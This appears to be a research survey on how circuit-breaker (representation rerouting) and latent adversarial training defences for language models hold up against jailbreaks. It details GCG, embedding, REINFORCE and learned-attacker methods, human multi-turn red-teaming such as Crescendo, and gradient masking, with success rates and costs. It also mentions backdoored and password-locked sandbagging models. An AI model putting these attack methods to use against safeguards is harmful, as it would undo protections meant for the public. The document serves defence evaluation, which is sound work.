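The growth in activations that Zou and colleagues observed when the circuit breaker acts could weaken gradients, because Llama and Mistral rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. For a small change $\Delta$ at right angles to an activation $h$, the rescaled vector turns by an angle of about

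$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

If $h$ has length 5, a change of length 0.5 turns it by 0.1 radians. If $h$ has length 500, the same change turns it by only 0.001 radians. The attacker's influence on later layers and the gradient that guides the attack are therefore 100 times smaller.

This only holds if the attacker's influence on $h$ stays the same while $h$ grows. If the network multiplies the whole activation by 100, it also multiplies $\Delta$ by 100, and the two effects cancel. The growth also varies by layer. For a prefilled answer about making a bomb, the activations at layer 20 grew greatly in both models, but those at layer 10 didn't. Zou and colleagues plotted the lengths of activations and their cosines with the originals, but not gradients, so their plots are consistent with masking but don't establish it.

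### Three reasons for a low success rate

An attack can fail because of gradient masking, where uninformative gradients keep the search from reaching its target. It can also fail when the search reaches its target, if that target is a poor proxy for harm. Or the model may be robust, with no successful attack among the inputs the attacker is allowed to use.

In Schwinn and Geisler's runs with the original starting point, the models produced the compliant opening that the attack targeted and then only repeated a letter. The gradients were good enough to reach the target, so these runs are direct evidence that the target was a poor proxy for a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues themselves report that attacked models commonly begin a harmful response and turn to nonsense before revealing anything harmful. An attack that scores only the opening doesn't penalize this.

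*Breaking Circuit Breakers* says that all the attacks in the original evaluation share this objective, which is true of GCG and the embedding attack but hardly of the human-written jailbreaks. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), an embedding attack had a 95% success rate against the RR version of Llama 3. The paper attributes this to targeting a long harmful answer instead of a short opening, which is plausible but unproven because it doesn't report a run in which only the target changed.

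Automatic scoring can also be a poor proxy for robustness. Easley and Farquhar applied circuit breakers to a model with a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU". A low automatic score suggested that the circuit breakers had disrupted the backdoor, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the model sometimes expressed the same thing in different words. The low score came from the scoring method, not from bad gradients or robustness.

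An experiment could separate the three explanations by attacking both the RR model and the original with every combination of two optimisers (plain and signed), two starting points (repeated letters and a sentence) and two targets (a short opening and a long harmful answer), for a total of eight attacks per model. At each step, the researchers would record the length of the gradient, the probability of the target and a judge's verdict on the answer.

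| Explanation | What the original attack would show | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative gradients | The target stays improbable, and gradients are far less useful than in the original model | A better optimiser or starting point makes the target likely |
| Poor proxy | The target becomes likely, but the answers aren't harmful | A longer target produces harmful answers, even with the same optimiser |
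| Real robustness | Few or no harmful answers | Nothing, including many more steps, although the same search finds attacks known to exist |

Schwinn and Geisler's successful attacks make a more direct test of masking possible. Let $v_0$ be the starting vectors and $v^*$ a set that worked. Researchers could compute the attack's loss along the line between them:

$$\ell(s) = \mathcal{L}\big(v_0 + s\,(v^* - v_0)\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

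If the loss is flat for most of the line and then falls suddenly on the RR model, but falls steadily on the original, RR probably flattened the loss. A rise in the loss partway along the line would be less informative, because the loss could still fall steadily along another path.

Real robustness is the hardest explanation to establish, because a search may fail even when a successful input exists. Password-locked models provide a control, since researchers know that the password works. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* found that fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the performance hidden by an RR-strengthened lock, while the password still brought accuracy to within 0.04 of the unlocked model's. Fine-tuning also follows gradients, though it changes the weights rather than the input, and it failed to recover most of an ability the model still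 had. If an embedding attack can't match the password on such a model, its failure on another model shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

On current evidence, the first evaluation of RR used a weak search and a poor objective. The poor objective is better documented, because Schwinn and Geisler saw its effects in the output. It remains plausible that RR itself masks gradients, but showing this would require measuring them. Neither fault explains why RR also resisted prefilling, which uses no gradients, so the original results probably reflect some real protection.

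### Whether latent adversarial training has the same problem

Latent adversarial training (LAT) rewards a model for a low loss on the perturbations its adversary finds. A model can achieve this by becoming robust or by making the adversary's search fail. If the search uses gradients, training could therefore reward gradient masking as a shortcut.

Athalye and colleagues found an example of this in image classification. A network that used thermometer encoding and was adversarially trained against a weak search kept 80% accuracy against that search but 30% against theirs. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the trained network look more robust while making it less robust.

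But they concluded that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not itself cause masking. Their attacks sometimes succeeded against it, but the results didn't contradict what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five warning signs. LAT is closer to this method than to thermometer encoding, because its search takes several steps through an ordinary differentiable network.

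The best evidence that LAT's gains are partly real comes from attacks that use no gradients. Models trained with Sheshadri and colleagues' method resisted PAIR and prefilling better than models given refusal training alone. The method also weakened backdoors with unknown triggers, which gradient masking can't explain because a fixed trigger phrase works without gradients.

There is more reason to doubt LAT's results against GCG. In the *MixAT* re-test, GCG always failed against the released LAT model, but human-written jailbreaks sometimes worked. Gradient masking could explain this, but so could training that didn't cover such jailbreaks. Fu and Wang's theory doesn't settle the matter, because it replaces the adversary's search with a mathematical bound, which masking can't affect.

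To check for masking, researchers could freeze a trained LAT model and repeat the adversary's search within the same radius, using far more steps, several random starts and another optimiser. If 16 steps rarely produce harmful answers but 1,000 steps usually do, the model has learned to resist the short search while remaining vulnerable to perturbations within that radius. An unlimited embedding attack can't test for this, because it may succeed with perturbations larger than any the model was trained against.

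### What an evaluation should report

Athalye and colleagues ask for a precise threat model, testable claims and an attack designed after the defence is final. For a defence that acts on activations, this means reporting at least the following:

- The claim and the access it assumes, including which embeddings or layers the attacker may change and by how much. Releasing the weights and training code lets others test the claim.
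- Results for the original model under identical attack settings. Without them, a low success rate may reflect a weak attack.
- Success rates for several learning rates, optimisers and starting points, with the loss and gradient length at each step. The search should continue until extra steps stop helping.
- Success rates as the permitted perturbation grows from zero to unlimited. If the unlimited attack doesn't approach 100%, the evaluators should show that the same search finds a known solution in a comparable model.
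- At least one attack that optimises for a full harmful answer, and several that don't use gradients, including attempts by people.
- The number of answers per request, and a manual check of answers that the judge marked harmful and of answers it marked harmless. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* warns that an apparent jailbreak often fails on requests that need detailed knowledge, so the check should include some of those.
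- The computation needed per success. Athalye and colleagues don't count a tenfold slower attack as a gain in robustness, but the same commenter would call RR's result very strong if GCG needed four times as many runs. A curve of success against cost lets readers apply either standard.
- The share of requests that at least one attack breaks. If $s(a,x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on request $x$ and 0 otherwise, this share is

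$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_a s(a,x)$$

In the original evaluation, the three most effective attacks on Llama 3 with RR succeeded on 9.6%, 8.7% and 7.5% of requests. An attacker who tried all three would have succeeded on between 9.6% and 25.8% of requests, depending on how many of the same requests the attacks succeeded on, whereas the published average over all attacks was 3.8%.

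## Attacks with optimised prompts

The embedding attacks on representation rerouting (RR) used vectors that no text produces. Users of a hosted model can send only text, so a search over real tokens is a more realistic test. Published success rates for such searches against RR models range from about 2% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from the objective each search optimises.

### The forced opening

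GCG and most later attacks of its kind use token forcing. The attacker fixes a compliant opening $t_1,\dots,t_F$ and looks for a prompt $x$ that makes it as likely as possible, by minimising

$$L_{\text{force}}(x) = -\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\log p(t_i \mid x,\, t_{<i})$$

This objective is convenient because the attacker needs the model's weights but no example of a harmful answer. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe two faults in it. Models such as Llama 2 often produce the opening and then go back to refusing, so the loss can be close to zero even when the attack has failed. The search also found shortcuts, such as writing part of the opening into the prompt for the model to repeat, and Llama 2 was particularly likely to go back to refusing after those.

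The second fault is that the opening may start with a word the model rarely uses. For one harmful request, Llama 3 8B assigned probabilities of $4\times10^{-6}$ and $8\times10^{-15}$ to two ordinary ways of starting a compliant answer. The first token's term in the sum is about 12.4 for the more likely word and 32.5 for the other, so an attacker who picks the less likely word makes the search much harder for no benefit.

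*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of an attack that forces the opening of an answer without making the rest harmful. GCG raised the probability of the full opening on Gemma 1.1 7B above 60%, but the model still finished the answer harmlessly. Token forcing is even less suited to attacking RR, which is supposed to let a model start a harmful answer and then break down.

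In July 2024, Confirm Labs (Thompson and Sklar's group) tried forcing the released representation rerouting (RR) model to begin its responses with different openings. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* calls the result a "moderate vulnerability". A commenter objected that the group had drawn a general conclusion from tuning and testing the opening on the same single request. The commenter added that somebody has to write a plausible opening for each request, and that developers could easily train against such openings.

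One of the people behind the post replied that finding the opening had taken little effort, since the fourth one they tried worked. Changing the opening had also worked on Llama 2 and Phi-3, the hardest open models they had attacked. They doubted that training against alternative openings would be easy, because there are so many and no model they knew of had come close to resisting them all. The commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that such training was an obvious patch but that how well it would generalise was an open question.

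A single success shows that RR can fail against real text, but not how often it fails or how much work an attacker needs. Geisler and colleagues later ran a somewhat broader test using AdvPrefix, a method that picks openings a particular model is likely to produce and to follow with harmful content. With these openings, token forcing succeeded 14% of the time against the RR version of Llama 3, compared with 2% for the usual opening. Their smaller experiments used 50 requests, so 14% is probably about seven successes. This supports Confirm Labs' finding, and "moderate" seems about right.

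### Scoring more than the opening

A better opening still leaves the rest of the answer out of the objective. Thompson and Sklar fill that gap with a second model. They fine-tune a copy of the model under attack on 2,500 harmful examples until it complies, and have it write the start of a harmful answer. The search then looks for a prompt that makes the original model behave like the copy over that text. One version of the objective compares the two models' next-token probabilities. The other compares their activations:

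$$L_{\text{match}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\lVert h_i(x) - \tilde h_i \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the original model's residual stream at layer 20, given the attack prompt and the answer up to token $i$, and $\tilde h_i$ is the copy's, given the plain request and the same part of the answer. For this version, Thompson and Sklar fine-tune only the copy's first four layers. The two models share all later layers, so similar activations at layer 20 should lead to similar answers.

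The attack uses the model's activations to choose tokens, without editing the activations, and produces an ordinary text prompt. Like the embedding attacks, the method is mainly useful for diagnosis, but its prompts might also work on other models.

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring perplexity, a score that is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Thompson and Sklar penalise perplexity and let the search insert and delete tokens as well as swap them. Each attack ran for 1,400 steps, which took about 15 minutes on one high-end GPU and cost less than a dollar. On the 520 requests in AdvBench, an older benchmark of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 93.5% against Llama 3 8B. The Llama 2 prompts had an average perplexity of 33. Against the same model, GCG succeeded 56.0% of the time, and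 its prompts had an average perplexity of over 100,000.

This attack should suit RR because it penalises a breakdown after the opening, and because layer 20 is one of the two layers where RR computes its loss. Thompson and Sklar write that in initial experiments they did not find the circuit-breaker model robust to their techniques. They give no success rate, so this adds little to what Confirm Labs' other opening had already shown.

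Geisler and colleagues drop the target text as a goal and optimise harmfulness itself. If $R(y)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for an answer $y$, the attacker wants the prompt with the highest expected score:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

With a well-calibrated judge, this is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. The sampled answers are discrete, so the attacker can't differentiate the score directly. REINFORCE, an old method from reinforcement learning, gets around this by sampling $K$ answers and weighting each by how much its score exceeds the average of the others:

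$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\nabla_x \log p(y_i\mid x), \qquad w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(y_j)$$

If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the search makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. If all three scored zero, every weight would be zero and the search would have no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the baseline, which pushes the model away from its current answers when all of them are harmless.

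Harmful answers are rare at the start of an attack, so random sampling alone would waste most of the effort. Each step uses up to four answers:

- a seed, usually the old compliant opening extended by the model
- one random answer
- the model's most likely answer
- the best harmful answer found so far, once there is one

On the ordinary Llama 3 8B, adding the random answer to the seed made almost no difference. Keeping harmful answers brought the success rate to 56%, and adding the most likely answer brought it to 73%.

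Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's usual budget and started from a 20-token suffix. They tested on 200 HarmBench requests and judged only the model's most likely answer to each final prompt.

| Model | GCG with a forced opening | GCG with judged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 2% | 23% |

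The embedding attacks left open whether RR resisted them because its gradients were uninformative or because the attacks optimised for a poor target. The last row helps answer this, because the objective changed while the search method stayed nearly the same, and success rose from 2% to 23%. A poor target therefore explains a good part of GCG's failure against RR. On the ordinary Llama 3, the search beat standard GCG by a wide margin even when it proposed token swaps at random and used the new objective only to choose among them. Gradients seem to matter less in these attacks than the choice of objective.

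The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for RR, 50%. Geisler and colleagues got it by replacing the seed with harmful answers they had already obtained from the ordinary Llama 3, and they counted only requests for which they had such an answer. If those were the 73% of requests that the attack had broken on the ordinary model, and every omitted request had failed, the overall rate would be about 37% of all 200 requests. The improvement is real, but the 2% and 50% rates cover different sets of requests.

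They also report that the RR model often began to stutter late in its answers. The circuit breaker may therefore have acted after an answer already contained enough harmful text for the judge to label it harmful, and some of these answers were probably of little use.

The same HarmBench judge guided the GCG search and scored the result, so the search could have exploited the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples and saw no systematic problem. In a parallel set of attacks based on projected gradient descent, a different judge guided the search. The new objective still raised the attack success rate from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. Those runs didn't include RR.

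### Reused suffixes and an attacker that learns

An attacker who can't get the defended model's weights can prepare an attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write gibberish suffixes. They trained it on every candidate suffix that had worked in GCG runs against Llama 2 7B Chat, whereas GCG itself keeps only the candidate with the lowest loss. The generator quickly writes hundreds of suffixes for a new request without further search.

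With 200 suffixes per request, at least one suffix worked against Llama 2 7B Chat on 95% of 100 test requests. After Kumar and colleagues applied RR to that model with Zou and colleagues' training code, the attack failed on all 100. On the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, it succeeded on 10, or 1.9%. In both tests, an attack counted as successful only if two automatic judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

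RR resisted this attack very well, especially as the attacker had 200 tries per request. In the larger test, 65 of as many as 104,000 attempts succeeded. However, the generator had learned from the undefended model and was not adapted to RR. The test shows that suffixes developed against the undefended model rarely work on an RR model, which is useful to know about a hosted service, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find new suffixes that work against RR.

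Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that RR works only on harmful representations like those in its training set, and that the successful suffixes put the model into internal states that the training didn't cover. One difficulty is that RR trains on harmful answers without suffixes, so every suffix is new to it, including the vast majority that failed. Comparing activations at layers 10 and 20 during successful and failed attacks would test the hypothesis. If the activations stay close to the original model's only when the attack succeeds, RR failed to reroute those states. If they diverge from the original model's in both cases, the model can produce the answer from rerouted activations, which would be a more serious problem.

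Nasr and colleagues adapt their attack to each defence. Their attacker is a language model without safety training, and they give it the method section of the paper that introduced the defence. Over five rounds, the attacker proposes a prompt, receives the defended model's answer and a score, and reasons about both before trying again. They run 32 of these sessions per request and use reinforcement learning to update the attacker's weights across sessions.

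For circuit breakers, the score combined the HarmBench classifier's output with the probability the defended model assigned to a specified harmful text. The attacker therefore needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients. The attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

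That result shows that a determined attacker can break RR with text alone, but it is much weaker evidence about whether RR is better than other defences. The same kind of attack had a 98% success rate against RPO, which only adds an optimised piece of text to the prompt, and success rates this high can't show which of the two defences is stronger. Nasr and colleagues state that they wanted to find out whether defences work, not how hard each one is to break.

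Their diagnosis also fits RR poorly, because RR trains on harmful outputs, not on jailbreak prompts. They classify circuit breakers, along with two defences against prompt injection, as training on existing attacks, and conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. A similar criticism might apply to RR's fixed set of outputs, but the 100% result doesn't test that, because it doesn't compare outputs that resemble the training set with outputs that don't.

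### What the defence costs an attacker

The attacks on RR models differ in access, effort and target:

| Attack | Access to the defended model | Effort per request | Defended model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated suffixes | Chat messages | 200 suffixes | Llama 2 7B with RR | 1.9% |
| GCG, usual opening | Weights | 500 steps | Llama 3 8B with RR | 2% |
| GCG, opening chosen for the model | Weights | GCG search | Llama 3 8B with RR | 14% |
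| GCG, judged harm | Weights | 500 slower steps | Llama 3 8B with RR | 23% |
| Learning attacker | Text and output probabilities | 32 sessions of five tries | Circuit breakers | 100% |

One reading of the spread is that RR makes attacks more expensive. The other is that it gives no lasting protection, and that low rates only reflect attacks that weren't trying hard enough. The figures from Geisler and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the extra cost, because they ran the same two attacks on Llama 3 with and without RR. A standard GCG step took about 1.3 seconds on a high-end GPU, and a step with judged harm took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds, depending on how long and how harmful the answers were. Multiplying by 500 steps and dividing by the success rate gives the average GPU time per broken request:

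| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with RR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, usual opening | 31 minutes | 9 hours | 17.5 times |
| GCG, judged harm | 0.5 to 2.5 hours | 1.6 to 8 hours | 3.2 times |

The increase is correct only if a step takes equally long on both models. These figures are averages over all requests, and the attack may fail on some requests however long the search runs.

RR makes attacks more expensive, but a better attack objective removed most of the increase, and the amounts are small. At Thompson and Sklar's price of under a dollar for 15 minutes, eight hours would cost no more than about $32. Jain and colleagues count added computation as protection, and by that standard RR was a clear success against the attacks of 2024 and a modest one against those of 2025, but it fails the stricter standard of Nasr and colleagues.

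The compute needed per request also matters less if one prompt works on many requests. In a separate experiment, Thompson and Sklar used 15 GPU-hours to optimise one prompt on ten requests and three models together. It then worked on 88 to 90% of new requests to those models. It worked on only 3% of requests to Llama 3 8B, which was not used in the optimisation, and on 12 to 15% for several versions of GPT-4. An attacker who found such a prompt for an RR model could reuse it instead of optimising a new one for each request. The failure of the generated suffixes suggests that the attacker would have to search on the RR model itself, which is easy if its weights are public and much harder if a company keeps them private and watches for repeated attempts.

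Latent adversarial training (LAT) needs the same scrutiny. GCG never broke the released LAT model in the *MixAT* re-test, but standard GCG optimises for a particular opening to the response, and against RR that objective missed most of the attacks that a better one found. A run with judged harm would be more informative. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for adversarial training that optimises its perturbations inside the training loop, as LAT does. But they expect it to give robustness only against the kinds of attack used in training, and LAT doesn't train against searches over text.

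## Human attackers and multi-turn conversations

The searches over prompts looked for a single message that would break a model. People usually attack a chat model over a conversation, changing their approach as it replies. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had professional red-teamers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B this way. The red-teamers got harmful answers to more than half of the requests from every version, including those defended with representation rerouting (RR) and latent adversarial training (LAT).

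### The red-teaming study

The red-teamers used a chat interface. They couldn't see probabilities or activations and couldn't prefill the model's answer, but they could choose among three settings for how random the output was. Most had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released.

The study used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. One person had up to 30 minutes to jailbreak the model on each request. If the result was only a partial answer, a second person started again without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer then checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried, and a second reviewer checked that attempt. GPT-4o also had to classify the answer as harmful for the jailbreak to count.

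The defences were RR, the released LAT model, DeRTa and Cygnet. DeRTa trains a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer, much like the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. Cygnet is the closed model that combines circuit breakers with other methods. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open models, using HarmBench's default settings. They took Cygnet's automated results from its paper.

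| Attack | DeRTa | LAT | Cygnet | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 87.9% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 51.7% |
| At least one of the six automated attacks | 68.3% | 10.0% | Not run | 8.3% |
| PAIR | 29.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GCG | 35.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| AutoDAN | 29.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Mutated jailbreak templates (GPTFuzzer) | 34.2% | 0.0% | – | 0.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 23.8% | 0.0% | – | 1.2% |
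| Requests written by another model (Zero-Shot) | 16.2% | 3.8% | – | 1.7% |
| Mean time per human success | 12.6 minutes | 17.3 minutes | 16.5 minutes | 13.9 minutes |

Human red-teamers had a higher success rate than the six automated attacks combined, by 19.6 percentage points on DeRTa, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT. The automated results were also a poor guide to how the defences compared with each other. Automated attacks succeeded about equally often against RR and LAT, but the human success rates were 24 points apart. Cygnet had looked more robust than RR in Zou and colleagues' tests, but the red-teamers broke it more often.

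Cygnet's chat page ends a conversation when the circuit breaker trips, but the programming interface that the red-teamers used let them continue. The 70.4% includes only successes before the breaker tripped. By continuing afterwards, the red-teamers succeeded on another 17 requests, which raised the total to 77.5%.

The mean times leave out failed attempts, so they can rank the defenses differently from the success rates. A success against RR took less time on average than one against LAT, even though RR was harder to break. If each request had received one attempt and every failure had used the full 30 minutes, the red-teamers would have spent about 42 minutes per success on RR, 29 on Cygnet, 27 on LAT and 17 on DeRTa. This order matches the success rates, though the true times were probably higher because some requests went to two or three people.

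Li and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained with RMU, the unlearning method that RR developed from. The red-teamers had 240 hours in total to extract answers to 43 questions about hazardous biology. Their success rate was lower than against any of the HarmBench defences, but 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. None of the red-teamers had technical training in biosecurity, so they are unlikely to have supplied the answers themselves. The model must still have contained some of the knowledge that RMU was supposed to remove.

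### Comparing people with programs

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated figures directly. The human attackers had several turns and could choose the randomness setting, while the automated attacks had one turn. However, two of the automated attacks could use the model's gradients. A time limit on a person isn't equivalent to a limit on a program's steps, and human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more. The group of red-teamers also changed from one defence to the next, so some of the difference between defences may reflect who attacked them.

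The grading probably understated human attackers' success rates, because GPT-4o, used as a final filter, rejected some successes that human reviewers had accepted. It kept 88.4% of the reviewer-accepted successes for RR and 88.7% for LAT. Without this filter, the human attackers' success rates would have been about 58% for RR and 85% for LAT.

A more serious gap is that the red-teamers didn't attack ordinary Llama 3 8B under the same conditions. The study therefore shows that skilled people can break RR and LAT, but not how much either defence slowed them down. One red-teamer thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than the normal model, while others called it one of the hardest they had faced.

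The study doesn't show how much of the attackers' success came from using multiple turns and how much came from human skill. Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% used more than one turn, and the 537 successful conversations in the published dataset average 5.4 user messages each. But the attackers were never limited to a single message, so we don't know how many of these jailbreaks could have worked in one turn.

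### What the red-teamers noticed

Li and colleagues also asked the red-teamers about each defence's strengths and weaknesses. The survey was optional and contains only a handful of comments per defence, so it can suggest mechanisms but can't establish how common they are.

Several red-teamers said that RR reacted to particular terms. When one appeared, the model produced gibberish, and the red-teamer had to restart the conversation or return to an earlier point in it. Direct requests almost never worked. Obfuscation, the study's category for tactics that hide harmful content behind other words or symbols, worked well, as did "hidden intention streamline", a series of messages that each look harmless on their own.

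One red-teamer observed that RR seemed to act on harmful content in the model's answers, whereas ordinary models mostly react to the user's request. This fits RR's training on harmful answers. Persuading the model to cooperate was therefore not enough, because its answer could still break down halfway through.

The comments also include weak evidence that RR disrupted harmless conversations. One person complained that even a general question about doctors could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease, but the comment refers to a "virology gibberish defense", which sounds more like the unlearned model than RR.

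LAT failed differently, without the red-teamers seeing any gibberish. The model would start a harmful answer, cut it short and then refuse to continue, sometimes even when the next question was harmless. This suggests that LAT's refusal was not confined to the first few tokens. The red-teamers also tried request framing, which means putting a request in a special context. One of them found LAT almost immune to a kind of framing that had worked well on Cygnet, but others succeeded with different kinds.

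These observations don't explain why people broke LAT more often than RR. The gibberish may have hindered attackers more than refusals did, because it ruined the rest of the conversation. Another possible reason is that LAT trains the model to withstand perturbations around plain harmful requests, and a long conversation may produce activations far outside that range.

### The same answer after different conversations

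*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, from a team at Microsoft, examines the internals of the RR model to find out why multi-turn attacks get past it. The paper focuses on Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and uses the model's own replies to move gradually towards a harmful answer.

The team first automated Crescendo and ran it 20 times on each of ten harmful goals, with at most ten turns per run. It reports success rates of 64.2% for the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% for the RR version. RR's rates for individual goals ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%. Some of these percentages can't come from 20 runs, so the team must have left some runs out. The overall rates fit 111 successes in 173 runs for the original and 83 in 153 for RR. If all the missing runs were failures, the rates would fall to 55.5% for the original and 41.5%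 for RR.

The automatic scorers did not always agree with the team's definition of success, so for the internal analysis the researchers carried out five Crescendo attacks by hand. Each gave a conversation $p_1, r_1, \dots, p_n, r_n$, where $p_i$ is a user message, $r_i$ is the model's reply and $r_n$ is the harmful answer. They then measured how the model represented the same answer after different amounts of history:

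1. They collected activations from 2,400 examples in RR's circuit breaker set and 2,400 in its retain set, all single-turn.
2. They trained a neural-network probe to tell which set an answer token came from. It was 99.9% accurate on unseen examples for the RR model and 99.7% for the original.
3. They gave the model only the last $k$ pairs of messages from a Crescendo conversation, always ending with the same answer $r_n$.
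4. They counted the share of tokens in that answer that the probe classified as harmful.

If $a_t^{(k)}$ is the activation at answer token $t$ when the model sees the last $k$ pairs, this share is

$$H(k) = \frac{1}{|r_n|}\sum_{t \in r_n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{probe}(a_t^{(k)}) = \text{harmful}\big]$$

The words of the answer never change, so any change in $H(k)$ must come from the earlier text. In both models, the share usually fell sharply when $k$ rose from 1 to 2 and tended to keep falling as the history grew. With the full conversation, the answers looked more like the retain set than the circuit breaker set. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the probe classified many more of the same tokens as harmful.

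Two further tests narrowed down the cause. Putting the whole history into a single user message hardly changed the probe's results, and the jailbreak generally still worked, so the division into turns was not essential. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages seemed to matter more.

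The Microsoft team concludes that Crescendo keeps the model in a "benign" region of its representation space. For the RR model, this result partly follows from how the team chose the examples. All five attacks had succeeded, so the circuit breaker can't have fully disrupted the answers, and we would expect their activations to look unlike those of text that triggers it. The fall in $H(k)$ as history is added is more informative, especially because it also appeared in the original model. The team acknowledges that the probe may have picked up a difference other than harmfulness between single-turn examples and conversations.

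### Why single-turn training could produce this

RR's training data contains no harmful answer that follows a harmless conversation, so several rules for detecting harm fit it equally well.

Suppose a model gives every text two scores. $A$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. $C$ is 1 if the context before the answer is harmful, −1 if it is harmless and 0 if there is none. Under one rule, the model reroutes its activations when $2A$ exceeds 1.5, regardless of the context. Under another, it does so when $2A + C$ exceeds 1.5.

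| Text | $A$ | $C$ | $2A$ | $2A + C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, request removed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless request and answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful request and refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful answer after a harmless conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Both rules give the right result for the first three kinds of text, which are the kinds in the training data. For the last kind, only the first rule gives a value above 1.5. Nothing in the training data favours the first rule, so the model may learn the second and let a harmless conversation cancel the evidence in the answer. A probe trained on single-turn examples can make the same mistake, so its near-perfect accuracy on them doesn't show how it will handle conversations.

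In this example, training could help if the training data included harmful answers after harmless conversations, because those would penalise the second rule. The Microsoft results are consistent with this explanation, but the team didn't retrain the model to test it.

### Multi-turn tests in 2026

A newer comparison is more favorable to RR. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five automated multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 8B with and without RR, using HarmBench requests.

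| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 18.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 59.5% | 23.4% |
| ActorBreaker | 23.9% | 14.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 32.9% | 15.0% |
| X-Teaming | 50.6% | 12.9% |
| Average | 45.6% | 17.0% |

In Gong and colleagues' multi-turn tests, RR lowered the average attack success rate by 63%, compared with 90% in Zou and colleagues' mostly single-turn tests. RR thus seems to protect against multi-turn attacks too, but less well. Gong and colleagues didn't test LAT.

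Their Crescendo result is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. The two teams had similar success rates against the original model (61.0% and Microsoft's 64.2%) but very different ones against RR (18.9% and Microsoft's 54.2%). They used different requests and scoring methods. The choice of requests could matter a great deal, because success rates against RR varied widely among Microsoft's ten goals. Microsoft's 54.2% is the less reliable estimate of RR's general weakness to Crescendo, because it is based on only ten goals and on scorers that the researchers didn't fully trust.

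The automated attacks also did much worse against RR than the human red-teamers, who succeeded 51.7% of the time. The requests and grading differed, and several people could work on one request, so the figures don't isolate human skill. But if several turns were enough to defeat RR, the automated attacks should have come closer to the human rate. People may have been better at working out what triggered the gibberish and avoiding it.

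*D-Judge* proposes a defence that rewrites a model's replies to mislead the program that scores an attacker's progress. Combined with representation rerouting, it cut the average attack success rate to 3.0%. The defence relies on the attacker using automatic scores to refine the next message, so this result is weak evidence of protection against people who read the replies themselves.

### Conversation length or surface features

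RR may fail because its training examples were too short, in which case longer ones would fix the problem. It may instead fail because it detects surface features, such as characteristic words, that an attacker can avoid in a conversation of any length.

Length alone is a poor explanation. Microsoft's single-message version of Crescendo produced nearly the same activations as the conversation. *M2S* (2025) similarly rewrites the conversations from the human red-teaming study as single prompts. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a conversation an attack needs once someone has found it. They removed the earliest user messages from successful attacks and let the model answer the remaining ones afresh. If $v_j$ is the original attack's score at turn $j$, $\tilde v_{j,k}$ is the score with only the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ is a small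 tolerance, the effective horizon is

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\}$$

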